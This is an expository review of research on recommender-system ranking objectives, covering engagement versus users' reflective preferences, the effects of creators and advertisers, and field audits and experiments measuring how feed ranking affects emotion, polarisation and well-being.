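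The same person may want calm music at work and the distracting singer in the evening, so Shirali's system has to infer what the user wants anew in each session. The user has to steer it again each time, and in a session of four recommendations, steering would never leave the user better off.

Users can steer the system more easily if they can make a small extra effort that it can observe, such as clicking a button to show disinterest. The click reveals what kind of user they are, so they can accept the tempting item up to 40% of the time instead of always refusing it. If the click lowers the user's utility by 0.5, the critical horizon in the example falls from 5 to 3.65. X's "not interested" option is roughly this kind of signal.

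These results probably understate the burden. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system has a fully accurate model of how each group of users behaves. Real users have to guess both what an item is worth and what effect ignoring it will have.

### Who says the reflective self is right?

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, and their results depend on this choice. Their formula gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive self gets from staying. If each extra item brought 0.6 units of pleasure that did count, the user would lose 0.4 units per extra item instead of 1, and utility at p = 0.5 would be 2.1 instead of 1.5. If each extra item brought a full unit, the harm would disappear.

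One objection is that designers should not decide which of a person's preferences are the real ones, because doing so is paternalistic. People who say they want more documentaries may be describing who they would like to be. Someone who watches comedy clips after a hard day isn't obviously making a mistake, even if that morning they would have chosen a different way to spend the evening.

The objection has force, but it does not justify ranking by engagement, which follows the impulsive self's choices whenever the two selves conflict. Researchers have measured gaps between what users say they want and what they engage with, which suggests that such conflicts are common enough to matter. A platform can also let users decide. Kleinberg and colleagues propose counting how many people choose to add break reminders to their own feeds. If more people add them as engagement rises, users are showing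 that they want help to stop, and the designer can act on that without a theory of the true self.

In the two-selves model, reminders should shorten unwanted sessions, because an interruption gives the reflective self a chance to leave. But *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a campaign of sleep reminders increased both late-night and overall use in a field experiment on a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The model may be too simple because it treats a reminder as one more item in an otherwise fixed stream, while the feed keeps adapting to what people do.

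Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, avoid the question of inner selves. They give each item two properties for each user: enrichment, which is whatever the user really wants to get from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ · enrichment + (1 − λ) · temptation

Here λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing among options, including things outside the service. The table uses invented numbers and a λ of 0.4.

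| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Comedy | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Another app | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Exam revision | 12 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

If the user's alternative is another app with an enrichment of 1, a service that recommends only the documentary will lose them to that app. Recommending the comedy gives them 6. If the alternative is exam revision, which is worth 12, the comedy draws them away from it, and they would be better off if the service showed the documentary or nothing.

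A feed full of worthy items can therefore fail even by the standards users hold on reflection. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one, and use this difference to tell enrichment from temptation. Their method performed better than the alternatives in simulations and on a public set of film ratings. It would go wrong if people rated films to look serious, so the question of paternalism remains, in the form of how far to trust ratings.

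### Does coming back show that a service is worth using?

In the two-selves model, users open the app only when they expect to gain from it, so a return visit is evidence of value. If real users behaved this way, weights chosen for retention would tend to benefit them. But people may also return out of impulse, habit or social pressure.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate impulse from value by timing. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that each past session makes a return more likely in two ways, and that the effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of real benefit. The rate at which a user returns at time t is

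rate(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s) ]

where μ is a base rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The α terms measure how strongly a session pulls the user back through impulse (α₁) and through benefit (α₂), and the β terms measure how fast each pull fades. In the main simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive pull has dropped to 2% of its starting strength and the pull of real benefit to 37%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on return visits will reveal both.

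The method fails when the two effects fade at the same rate, as they might for someone with a lasting compulsion. The model leaves out long-term addiction, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may keep returning while their goals go unmet. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used about a million simulated sessions for a single user, or about 140 years of opening an app 20 times a day. A platform could pool data from similar users, but no one has yet shown that the method works on real users.

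*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to illustrate how retention could be a misleading sign of user well-being. The simulated users learn partly by habit and partly by planning. Under a recommender that maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly fell into addictive use, while those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left, so the users who stayed were the ones it harmed most. Livella and colleagues built the penalties for overuse into the simulation, which means it shows only that such a pattern is possible.

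The strongest evidence that return visits are a poor measure of value comes from real users, and it doesn't depend on their being impulsive. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real incentives to measure how much more than 1,000 American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms made students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use a platform when others do, the overall effect was negative. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), describes a trap in which many people feel pressed to use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. Older users may feel less of this pressure than students do.

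In the two-selves formula, this pressure would lower W, the value of the user's time elsewhere. With v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0.75, a visit is worth −0.5 when W is 1, so the user stays away. If the user's friends move their social life onto the app and W drops to 0.8, a visit is worth 1.1 and the user comes back. Retention has risen because the user's time elsewhere is worth less, not because the feed is better.

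## How creators and advertisers change the balance

The models so far contain only a platform and its users. Research on multi-stakeholder recommendation adds other parties, such as creators and advertisers. It draws on the economics of two-sided markets, which Rochet and Tirole developed to explain businesses that give their product away. Such a business often subsidises one side and charges the other. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, where restaurants pay for each reservation and diners pay nothing. They also concede that, in a trivial sense, any recommender serves the interests of the organisation that builds it. But how much the other parties get varies, and depends partly on how they react to the ranking.

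### Two advertisers and one slot

Platforms often auction their sponsored slots and choose the remaining items for relevance. Malthouse, Vakeel and colleagues (2019), in *A Multistakeholder Recommender Systems Algorithm for Allocating Sponsored Recommendations*, propose one score for both:

score = γ · (user utility) + (1 − γ) · (ad revenue)

When γ (gamma) is 0, the slot goes to the highest bidder. When γ is 1, revenue has no influence.

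Their motivating case is an advertiser, A, who bids slightly more than a rival, B, although B's product would suit the user much better. If A bids 1.00 and offers the user a utility of 0.3, while B bids 0.95 and offers 0.8, B wins the slot when 0.5γ is greater than 0.05(1 − γ), which means any γ above about 0.09. If B had bid only 0.50, γ would have to exceed 0.5. A small weight on users therefore changes the outcome only when the bids are close, which is also when the platform loses the least revenue from the change.

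Malthouse and colleagues tested the score on the order histories of 2,000 regular customers of an American online grocer. Each customer got 20 recommendations, at most three of them sponsored. The grocer had no sponsored items, so the researchers treated some brands as sponsored and drew the advertising prices at random. With a fifth of the items sponsored, lowering γ from 1 to 0.75 raised ad revenue by more than 40% but cut user utility by only 0.17%.

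The cap on sponsored items explains much of this favourable result. Advertisers could fill only 3 of the 20 places, so even a γ close to zero reduced users' total utility by only about half a percent. The prices were also random and therefore unrelated to how well a product suited the customer, whereas real advertisers might bid most for things people buy on impulse. User utility was predicted from past purchases, so a customer who regrets buying crisps every week would count as well served by more crisps.

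Malthouse and colleagues would like to measure both terms in money, by estimating how much a good recommendation adds to a customer's future spending. Software could then choose γ. This would solve the mismatch in units, but the user's benefit would count only to the extent that it increased later revenue.

### Creators who chase the weights

Creators compete for places in the ranking by changing what they make. The simpler form of the model by Milli and colleagues gives the user-optimal weights, and the full version has a producer behind each of the two items. Producers can put effort into attracting clicks, likes or any other action, but this effort does not improve the item. A producer gains 1 from ranking first and loses ½ae² from putting effort e into an action, where a is higher for actions that are harder to inflate.

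An extra unit of effort on action j raises the producer's score by the weight wⱼ. This raises the chance of ranking first by f · wⱼ, where f measures how likely a small change in score is to decide the order. The producer adds effort until the gain equals the extra cost, aⱼeⱼ, so at equilibrium:

eⱼ = f · wⱼ / aⱼ

Producers put effort into whatever the platform weights heavily and they can easily inflate. The two producers face the same weights, the same difficulty in inflating their scores and the same f, so they make the same effort. Their scores rise equally, so the gap between them stays the same and the user gets the better item exactly as often as if neither had made any effort.

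In the earlier example, the best weights for the user were 10 on a click and 1 on a survey answer. If survey answers are four times as hard to inflate, both producers put 40 times as much effort into clicks. With a equal to 2 for clicks and 8 for surveys, each puts in effort worth about 3.7% of the value of first place, and the better item still ranks first 89% of the time. This effort is wasted, but either producer would lose by stopping alone. The weaker one's chance of ranking first, for example, would drop from 11% to 5%.

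Users and producers therefore want different weights. The user-optimal weights don't depend on how easily producers can inflate an action, but producers are better off when the weight is on actions that are hard to inflate. YouTube made this kind of change when it relied less on views and more on likes and dislikes to curb clickbait titles. According to the model, the change would have saved creators some effort without benefiting viewers.

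YouTube presumably expected viewers to gain, most likely because the content itself would change, which the model leaves out. In the model, user utility depends only on which item ranks first. If both producers replace accurate headlines with sensational ones, the better article still ranks first, so the model records no loss even though the user reads a worse article than before. Milli and colleagues note that the result would not hold if effort improved the content.

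The result also requires producers to have equal costs. Suppose the weaker producer in the example is a content farm that can inflate clicks at half the stronger producer's cost. The same equations then rank the better item first only 69% of the time, down from 89%. On a real platform, many thousands of producers compete, and their costs are bound to differ.

The model leaves out how producers' responses to a shared incentive can affect users, as they did after Facebook's 2018 change. According to a leaked document that Milli and colleagues quote, political parties in the European Union felt strongly that the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook", and that this had led them into more extreme policy positions. The parties all faced the same incentive, as the two producers in the model do, but their efforts did not simply cancel out, because voters were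 now reading more negative posts.

The parties' claims that Facebook made them more negative are weaker evidence than a count of their posts would be, because the parties have an obvious motive to blame Facebook. An ordinary A/B test could not have settled the question, since it misses changes in what people post.

### Whether spreading exposure helps users

Creators also decide how much to make. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models this decision. Each creator chooses an output x, and a user's attention divides among creators in proportion to x · e^(βw), where w is how well a creator's work matches the user's taste and β (beta) is how strictly the recommender follows the match. The table shows an invented case with two creators, whose matches are 1 and 0.5. In this case, a unit of content costs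 as much to make as the user's whole attention is worth.

| β | Attention going to the better match | Average match for the user | Total content made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.04 |

When β is high, the better-matched creator gets nearly all the attention however little they make, and the other gains almost nothing by making more. Yao and colleagues prove that this happens whenever users share the same tastes and creators differ in how well they match those tastes. Raising β makes the recommender stricter, which always improves the match but, beyond some value of β, always reduces total output.

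In simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators, choosing the values of β to maximise the total match plus half of total output gave a result more than 20% better than near-exact matching. The gain came mainly from showing a wider range of creators to users with broad tastes, who lose least from it. But its size depends on the half weight given to output. More content helps users only if some of it is better or fresher than what they would otherwise have seen.

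*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by letting creators choose quality instead of quantity. In its model, creators are identical, and the platform ranks their items by quality and decides what share of recommendations each rank receives. Giving all recommendations to the top item always maximises the quality of what users see. But if each improvement costs a creator more than the last, the platform maximises the average quality of all items by sharing recommendations equally among all creators except the lowest-ranked.

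With three creators and a cost equal to the square of quality, their formula gives these results:

| Exposure | Quality users see | Average quality made |
|---|---|---|
| Top item only | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Split between the top two | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The two models give different results because creators can change different things in each. In the first, creators can't improve the match, so those who are losing give up. In the second, anyone can win with better work, so a bigger prize makes everyone try harder. A cooking channel can't easily become a chess channel, but it can make better cooking videos. Concentrating exposure is therefore safer among creators who make similar content than among creators who cover different subjects.

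Attracting more creators doesn't necessarily help either. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (*Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, 2025) model a platform that divides a fixed pool of rewards among creators. If it pays by rank and the rewards are small relative to the cost of top quality, existing creators compete until they only break even, and a newcomer with the same costs can't expect a profit. Users may benefit from this barrier. If n creators shared the pool, each would earn 1/n of it on average and couldn't spend more than that without losing money, so average quality would fall towards zero as n grew. Zhu and colleagues show that charging an entry fee and adding it to the reward pool can raise quality. In practice, a fee might also keep out talented beginners with no money, whom the model doesn't include.

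Creators' reactions also affect how a platform should handle noisy data. Recommenders often estimate a user's tastes from few observations, so engineers commonly use regularisation, which shrinks the estimate. This makes it steadier but also biases it. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) finds that the best amount of regularisation is generally lower when creators compete. The paper proves this, under certain conditions, for a single user who prefers popular content, and reports the same pattern in experiments with film ratings and Amazon reviews. For a user with niche tastes, weak regularisation is best whether or not creators compete. Creators in the model tailor their work to the platform's estimate rather than the user's real tastes, so bias in the estimate affects what they make as well as what the user sees. The finding doesn't apply directly to the weights in a ranking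 score, but it is a reason to be cautious about giving an accurate signal less weight only because it is noisy.

### Users who only have to be better off than leaving

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that maximises its advertising income, provided that no viewer is worse off using the service than leaving it. User benefit isn't part of the platform's objective. An item of quality q in a viewer's favourite category is worth v · q to them, where v is how much they care about quality. Each unit of attention they give to content or advertisements reduces their benefit by c.

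Suppose a feed has ten items, each worth 1.5 to the viewer, and c is 1. The viewer gains 5 from the content, so a platform that knows this can add 5 units of advertising before the viewer would rather leave. If creators improve their work until each item is worth 2, the gain from content doubles to 10, and the platform can double the advertising too. The viewer then spends 20 units of attention instead of 15, and in both cases is no better off than if they had left.

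A real platform doesn't know exactly how much each person values its content. It has to keep advertising low enough for the least interested viewers it wants to retain, so viewers who value the content more come out ahead. If the feed has 5 units of advertising because some viewers value each item at 1.5, a viewer who values each at 2 is left with a gain of 5. In this model, users benefit from what the platform doesn't know about them, and that benefit would shrink towards zero if the platform learned to adjust the advertising to each person's tolerance.

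The participation condition gives viewers some protection. It applies to each type of viewer separately, so the platform can't make up for one group's losses with another's gains. It also gives the platform a reason to encourage good content, since a feed of worthless items couldn't carry any advertising.

But the condition covers the feed as a whole, so enough good items can make up for a harmful one. It also assumes that people can judge what the feed is worth to them and act on it, which the impulsive users in the two-selves model can't always do. The minimum falls whenever leaving becomes less attractive, for instance through social pressure to stay, and the platform can then add more advertising without breaking the condition. Chen and colleagues model a platform with no rivals. A good competitor would raise the minimum by making leaving more attractive.

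The best feed for the platform also includes what Chen and colleagues call attention subsidies, which are recommendations worth less to the viewer than the attention they take. Showing a chess video to people with no interest in chess wastes their time, but the larger audience gives its creator a reason to make better videos for people who like chess. When Chen and colleagues remove advertising and maximise viewers' total benefit instead, the best feed still contains attention subsidies. An unwanted recommendation therefore does not prove that a platform has put creators or revenue ahead of its users, although the users who see it may not be the ones who benefit.

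If the platform knows every viewer's and creator's type, it chooses the same content as a planner who cares only about viewers, and then takes the whole benefit through advertising. When these types are private, it counts only the part of viewers' benefit that it can turn into advertising revenue. Under some further assumptions, compared with the planner, it then excludes more creators and gives none of the rest a larger audience. Average quality is no higher in any category, and categories with small audiences may disappear. Creators and viewers would both gain if the platform put more value on good content.

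Advertising can also make recommendations more relevant. In an extension of the model where the platform can pay creators in cash, when each advertisement earns more, the platform loses more by showing viewers items they don't want. It therefore pays its most able creators more and shows their work to fewer people who don't care for it.

### Listeners and artists

When a music service chooses between a hit and a song by a newcomer, it has to weigh the interests of listeners and artists. Unger, Li and colleagues propose a recommender that balances the two in *MS-Bridge*. It accounts for how much listeners play, how they engage and what feedback they give, along with outcomes for artists such as gaining new fans and keeping existing ones.

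To combine listeners' and artists' utilities, Unger and colleagues adapt a measure called Nash social welfare, which in its standard form multiplies utilities instead of adding them. A playlist worth 9 to listeners and 1 to artists scores 9, while one worth 5 and 4 scores 20, although its sum is lower. The choice of units does not affect the ranking, because doubling the scale on one side doubles every score. However, multiplying does not guarantee listeners a minimum, since the score still rises when they lose 10% if artists gain more than about 11%.

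Unger and colleagues tested the system on four industry datasets, two from Spotify and one each from Last.fm and Alibaba. They report that it beat existing methods on every objective for both sides. In a simulation, most users and artists were better off, and the benefits grew over time. These tests used past records and simulated behaviour, so they don't show how real artists would respond. The gains for listeners were also largely in engagement.

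Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that recommending a song to one listener doesn't make it less available to another. Recommending a job to one person, by contrast, creates a competitor for the next. In music, the scarce resource is the listener's time. Giving a place to a new artist leaves listeners worse off if they would have preferred another song, but they gain something if they discover a new favourite or if the exposure leads to more good music later.

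There is some field evidence that exposure increases creators' output. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, which found that creators who received extra exposure on a leading video platform made significantly more videos with no loss of quality. They also cite a field experiment by Zeng and colleagues (2024), which found that recommending by popularity increases viewing but can reduce production. Yao and colleagues report that sending more traffic to popular creators on Instagram often makes less prominent ones less active, though a non-disclosure agreement covers the details. A test that boosts one group of creators and measures only that group's output could therefore overstate what users gain.

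## What audits and experiments have measured

The formal models show how engagement and user benefit can diverge, but not how far they diverge on real services. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing engagement-based feeds with other feeds. They have found a gap between engagement and stated preference, mainly for political posts, and short-lived effects on mood. They have found almost no effect on general well-being, and they disagree about what that means.

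Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts normally differ. An effect of 0.5 SD would move an average person above about 69% of the comparison group, and one of 0.05 SD would move them above about 52%.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through an online survey platform. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their algorithmic timeline while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

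Participants then rated both sets of tweets, shuffled together. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about their own political opponents. The team registered its hypotheses and main analyses in advance. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD).

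| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to opponents, both by 0.24 SD, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side by 0.17 SD. But readers of the algorithm's tweets also felt a little happier (+0.12 SD), so the tweets it selected were more emotional in general, not just more upsetting. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention, but they were right only about happiness.

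Users' stated preferences slightly favored the algorithm over chronological order overall, but favored chronological order for political tweets. The algorithm must have made up the difference by choosing better non-political tweets or by showing more of them. The figure of 0.18 compares ratings of the political tweets the algorithm picked with ratings of those in the chronological timeline, so it reflects the algorithm's choices. Cunningham and colleagues incorrectly cite it as a lower rating for political tweets in general.

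The chronological timeline is an imperfect baseline because the algorithm influences it too. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write posts that it promotes. Both effects would make the two timelines more alike, so the audit may understate the algorithm's influence. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured stated preference and immediate emotion, but not well-being.

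### A timeline built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also used each person's ratings of about twenty tweets to simulate a timeline ranked by stated preference. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, then took the top ten, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

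People were bound to prefer this timeline, because the researchers had picked its tweets using their own answers. A real platform would have to predict those answers, and such predictions are often weak. The simulation is therefore better evidence of which kinds of tweets would gain or lose from the switch than of how much happier users would be with their feeds.

The new timeline also had a drawback. It was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the new timeline and the algorithm's. Many users who ask for less hostility seem to mean less hostility towards people like themselves.

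The small pool may partly explain this. The algorithm had picked about half of the tweets, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. Ties are unavoidable when twenty tweets share only three possible scores, so a platform can often apply a second criterion without overriding anyone's answers.

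### Experiments with artificial feeds

Engagement-based ranking can also let a minority of active users influence what everyone else sees. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested this on a news site built for the experiment. For each of four divisive topics, such as immigration, participants chose one of ten articles about the same event, then said whether they would like or share it. Their choices changed the ranking for the next person.

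In a first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 people saw articles in random order. Those with extreme views would have liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, and everyone else 30–40%. The main experiment had 1,534 participants and compared two rankings:

- **Neutral:** everyone saw the same list, and each click earned an article 1 point.
- **Engagement-based:** left-wing, centrist and right-wing users had separate lists, and a click followed by a like or share earned 101 points.

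Under the engagement-based ranking, left- and right-wing users clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. Since the two rankings differed in both personalisation and the reward for likes and shares, the experiment can't separate the two effects. In simulations, personalisation had the larger effect.

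A ratio of 101 to 1 is extreme, even compared with Facebook's former practice of weighting a long comment 30 times as heavily as a like. But real users can like, share and comment on the same article, which could strengthen the effect. The experiment measured engagement by recording which articles people clicked on and whether they would like or share them. Nobody asked participants whether they were glad to have read the articles, and some may have been.

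In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a small study of American social media users aged 19 to 24, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared what participants engaged with to what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage with them more.

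For the interviews, Kim and colleagues kept only people who had engaged with a low-quality kind of post and then given that kind one coin or none. Of the 38 people they checked, 34 met this condition. That share may overstate how common the problem is, because the condition was easy to meet. Ten coins among eight posts is an average of 1.25 each, so a post with one coin was hardly unwanted.

The final 20 participants then built a news feed from 15 posts for a fictional character, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total likes, shares and comments less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. They also contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking. In the Twitter simulation, by contrast, ranking by stated preference left fewer tweets from the other side. The difference may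 arise because people choosing for someone else may pick what they think that person ought to read, rather than what they would choose for themselves.

### Re-ranking live feeds

Researchers can use a browser extension to test different rankings of people's real feeds without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users. After three days of normal use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. The researchers used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension moved them down in one experiment and added more of them in another.

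Participants occasionally rated their emotions on a 100-point scale in the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness than a control group. Those who saw more hostile posts reported increases of about the same size. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt.

In a survey after the experiment, the treated and control groups reported similar emotions for the previous week. The placement of the in-feed questions helps explain why the answers there differed. In the first experiment, the extension put these questions where a hostile post had been in the original feed, so people in the control group had often just read one when they answered. The study is good evidence that hostile posts make people briefly angry, but it found no lasting effect on mood. After the experiment, however, people who had seen fewer hostile posts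 still felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party.

Engagement did not change by a statistically significant amount. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they viewed, compared with 5.0% in the control group. A larger study might have detected a small decrease. Stanford University (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Science*, suggested that such tools could one day let users control their own algorithms.

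The largest test of this kind did measure well-being. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings of Facebook, X and Reddit feeds on American users from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants each received one of these rankings or served as controls. Two rankings moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also moved down toxic posts. The other three each added one kind of new material: reliable news, political posts likely to interest both parties, or posts that challenged party stereotypes.

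The researchers measured well-being with the World Health Organization's five-question index of how often a person has felt, for example, cheerful, calm or rested in the past two weeks. The average effect across all five rankings was −0.003 standard deviations, and no single ranking had a significant effect.

An index of users' self-reported experiences on the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD. The index covers meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting experiences and content that is "bad for the world", and is closer to a measure of satisfaction than of well-being. The two rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes caused most of the drop. Hostility between parties, which four of the five rankings aimed to reduce, fell by 0.027 SD.

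Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, or about 11% of participants' time there. These headline figures almost exactly match the separate results for the two rankings that favoured compassion and reasoning. A simple average of all five rankings gives a smaller rise on X, about 0.13 minutes. Four of the five still increased time on X, which suggests that the company's own ranking was not maximizing engagement. Where that is true, a platform could improve another objective without losing engagement.

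### Switching the algorithm off and on

One way to find out what a ranking algorithm does to people is to show some of them a chronological feed instead. Cunningham and colleagues list several such tests by the platforms. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, and after ten days their time on the service was down by 3% and still falling. In a 2020 experiment lasting three months, similar feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

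These results confirm that ranking increases engagement, but they don't show whether it makes users worse off. In the two-selves model, a shorter session can mean either that the user avoided spending time they didn't want to spend or that the feed became dull.

In the 2020 experiment, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources also rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. If views fell in line with time spent, the average Facebook user saw about 36% more untrustworthy content in total, despite spending less time there (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36). On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher in the chronological feed.

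These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Twitter audit, in which the algorithm's tweets were angrier, because an angry tweet can come from a reliable source. The platforms' normal feeds also use quality terms that lower the scores of some bad content. Chronological order removes most of these terms along with the engagement predictions, so the tests compare the whole ranking system with almost no ranking. They can't show what would happen if a platform kept its quality terms and gave less weight to engagement.

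Independent researchers were later able to run such a test on X, because it lets users choose between the two kinds of feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

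Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching it off did not significantly reverse either effect, partly because people who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back.

The same thing could happen with well-being. If an algorithm leads someone to follow accounts that upset them, a chronological feed will keep showing those accounts. Switching the algorithm on therefore tests its effects better than switching it off, although people who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently from everyone else.

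Neither switch significantly affected the survey's measure of well-being. The table compares these results with those from the five new rankings. Negative numbers mean lower well-being. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors or p-values.

| Study | Change | Effect on well-being (SD) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | −0.033 | −0.10 to +0.04 |
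| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | −0.010 | −0.05 to +0.03 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, combined | −0.003 | −0.04 to +0.03 |

The estimate for switching the algorithm on is the least precise, because only about 1,200 participants started with a chronological feed. It is consistent with anything from no harm to a loss of 0.1 SD, which would be large for a change in ranking.

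### The dispute over near-zero averages

These results fit the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that ranking changes typically move well-being by less than 0.05 SD. They also fit the largest test, in which Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its 2018 change and found no difference. If equal numbers had the old and the new ranking, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.02 SD. This is strong evidence that the change did little for the average user, but both groups' feeds were still ranked mainly by predicted engagement, so the survey can't show what a feed designed for well-being would have done.

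Such averages may not be conclusive, partly because the experiments changed only a small part of people's social media use. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds on desktop computers but not on phones. They recorded about 8.5 minutes of use a day across the three sites, while about half of the participants reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day. Altering feeds for all of that time might have had a larger effect.

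The study also measured changes in well-being less precisely than changes in hostility between parties. It detected a change of 0.027 SD in hostility but would probably have missed one that size in well-being.

Another reason is that these experiments, like ordinary A/B tests, don't measure changes in what friends and creators post. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to reduce hostility further if a platform adopted a new ranking for everyone. The effect on well-being is harder to predict, because creators might make kinder posts or might find new ways to hold attention that the ranking does not detect.

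Serious harm to a few people may also barely change an average. If a better ranking spared 3% of users a loss of one standard deviation in well-being and did not affect anyone else, average well-being would rise by 0.03 SD, which the results of Stray and colleagues do not rule out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are fine for many people but could harm someone with an eating disorder if they filled the feed. YouTube has acted on a similar concern by making a change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content.

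Platform staff disagree about how often groups of users respond differently to ranking changes. Several companies at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often see large differences by country, age or amount of use. Other participants believed that most changes have a similar proportional effect on most groups. The published experiments don't show which view is right. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to compare groups reliably. Stray and colleagues found no clear differences in the effect on well-being by party, race or sex, but none of these categories identifies people who are especially vulnerable.

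An experiment could miss a harm for any of these reasons, but they are not evidence that the harm exists. A feed might also help a few isolated people a great deal, and the average would hide that too. A claim that engagement-based ranking damages a particular group needs to be tested in a study of that group, with a measure chosen in advance, because otherwise no null result could count against it.

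Studies of social media use as a whole also cannot replace studies of ranking. Stray and colleagues cite research that surveyed Twitter users repeatedly and found lower well-being shortly after they used the service. That is a correlation, and it concerns everything on Twitter, including the news people went there to read. Experiments in which people deactivate their accounts are better evidence of cause and effect, but deactivation removes friends' posts, followed accounts and time spent on the platform along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, whereas switching off its algorithm in 2020 did not.

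Narrower measures are more promising. One company at the workshop said that, in its experience, "a narrow scope works". It is possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but quite difficult to raise their general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2% while general well-being did not change, so a platform that measured only general well-being would have missed the effect.

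## Adding well-being signals to the score

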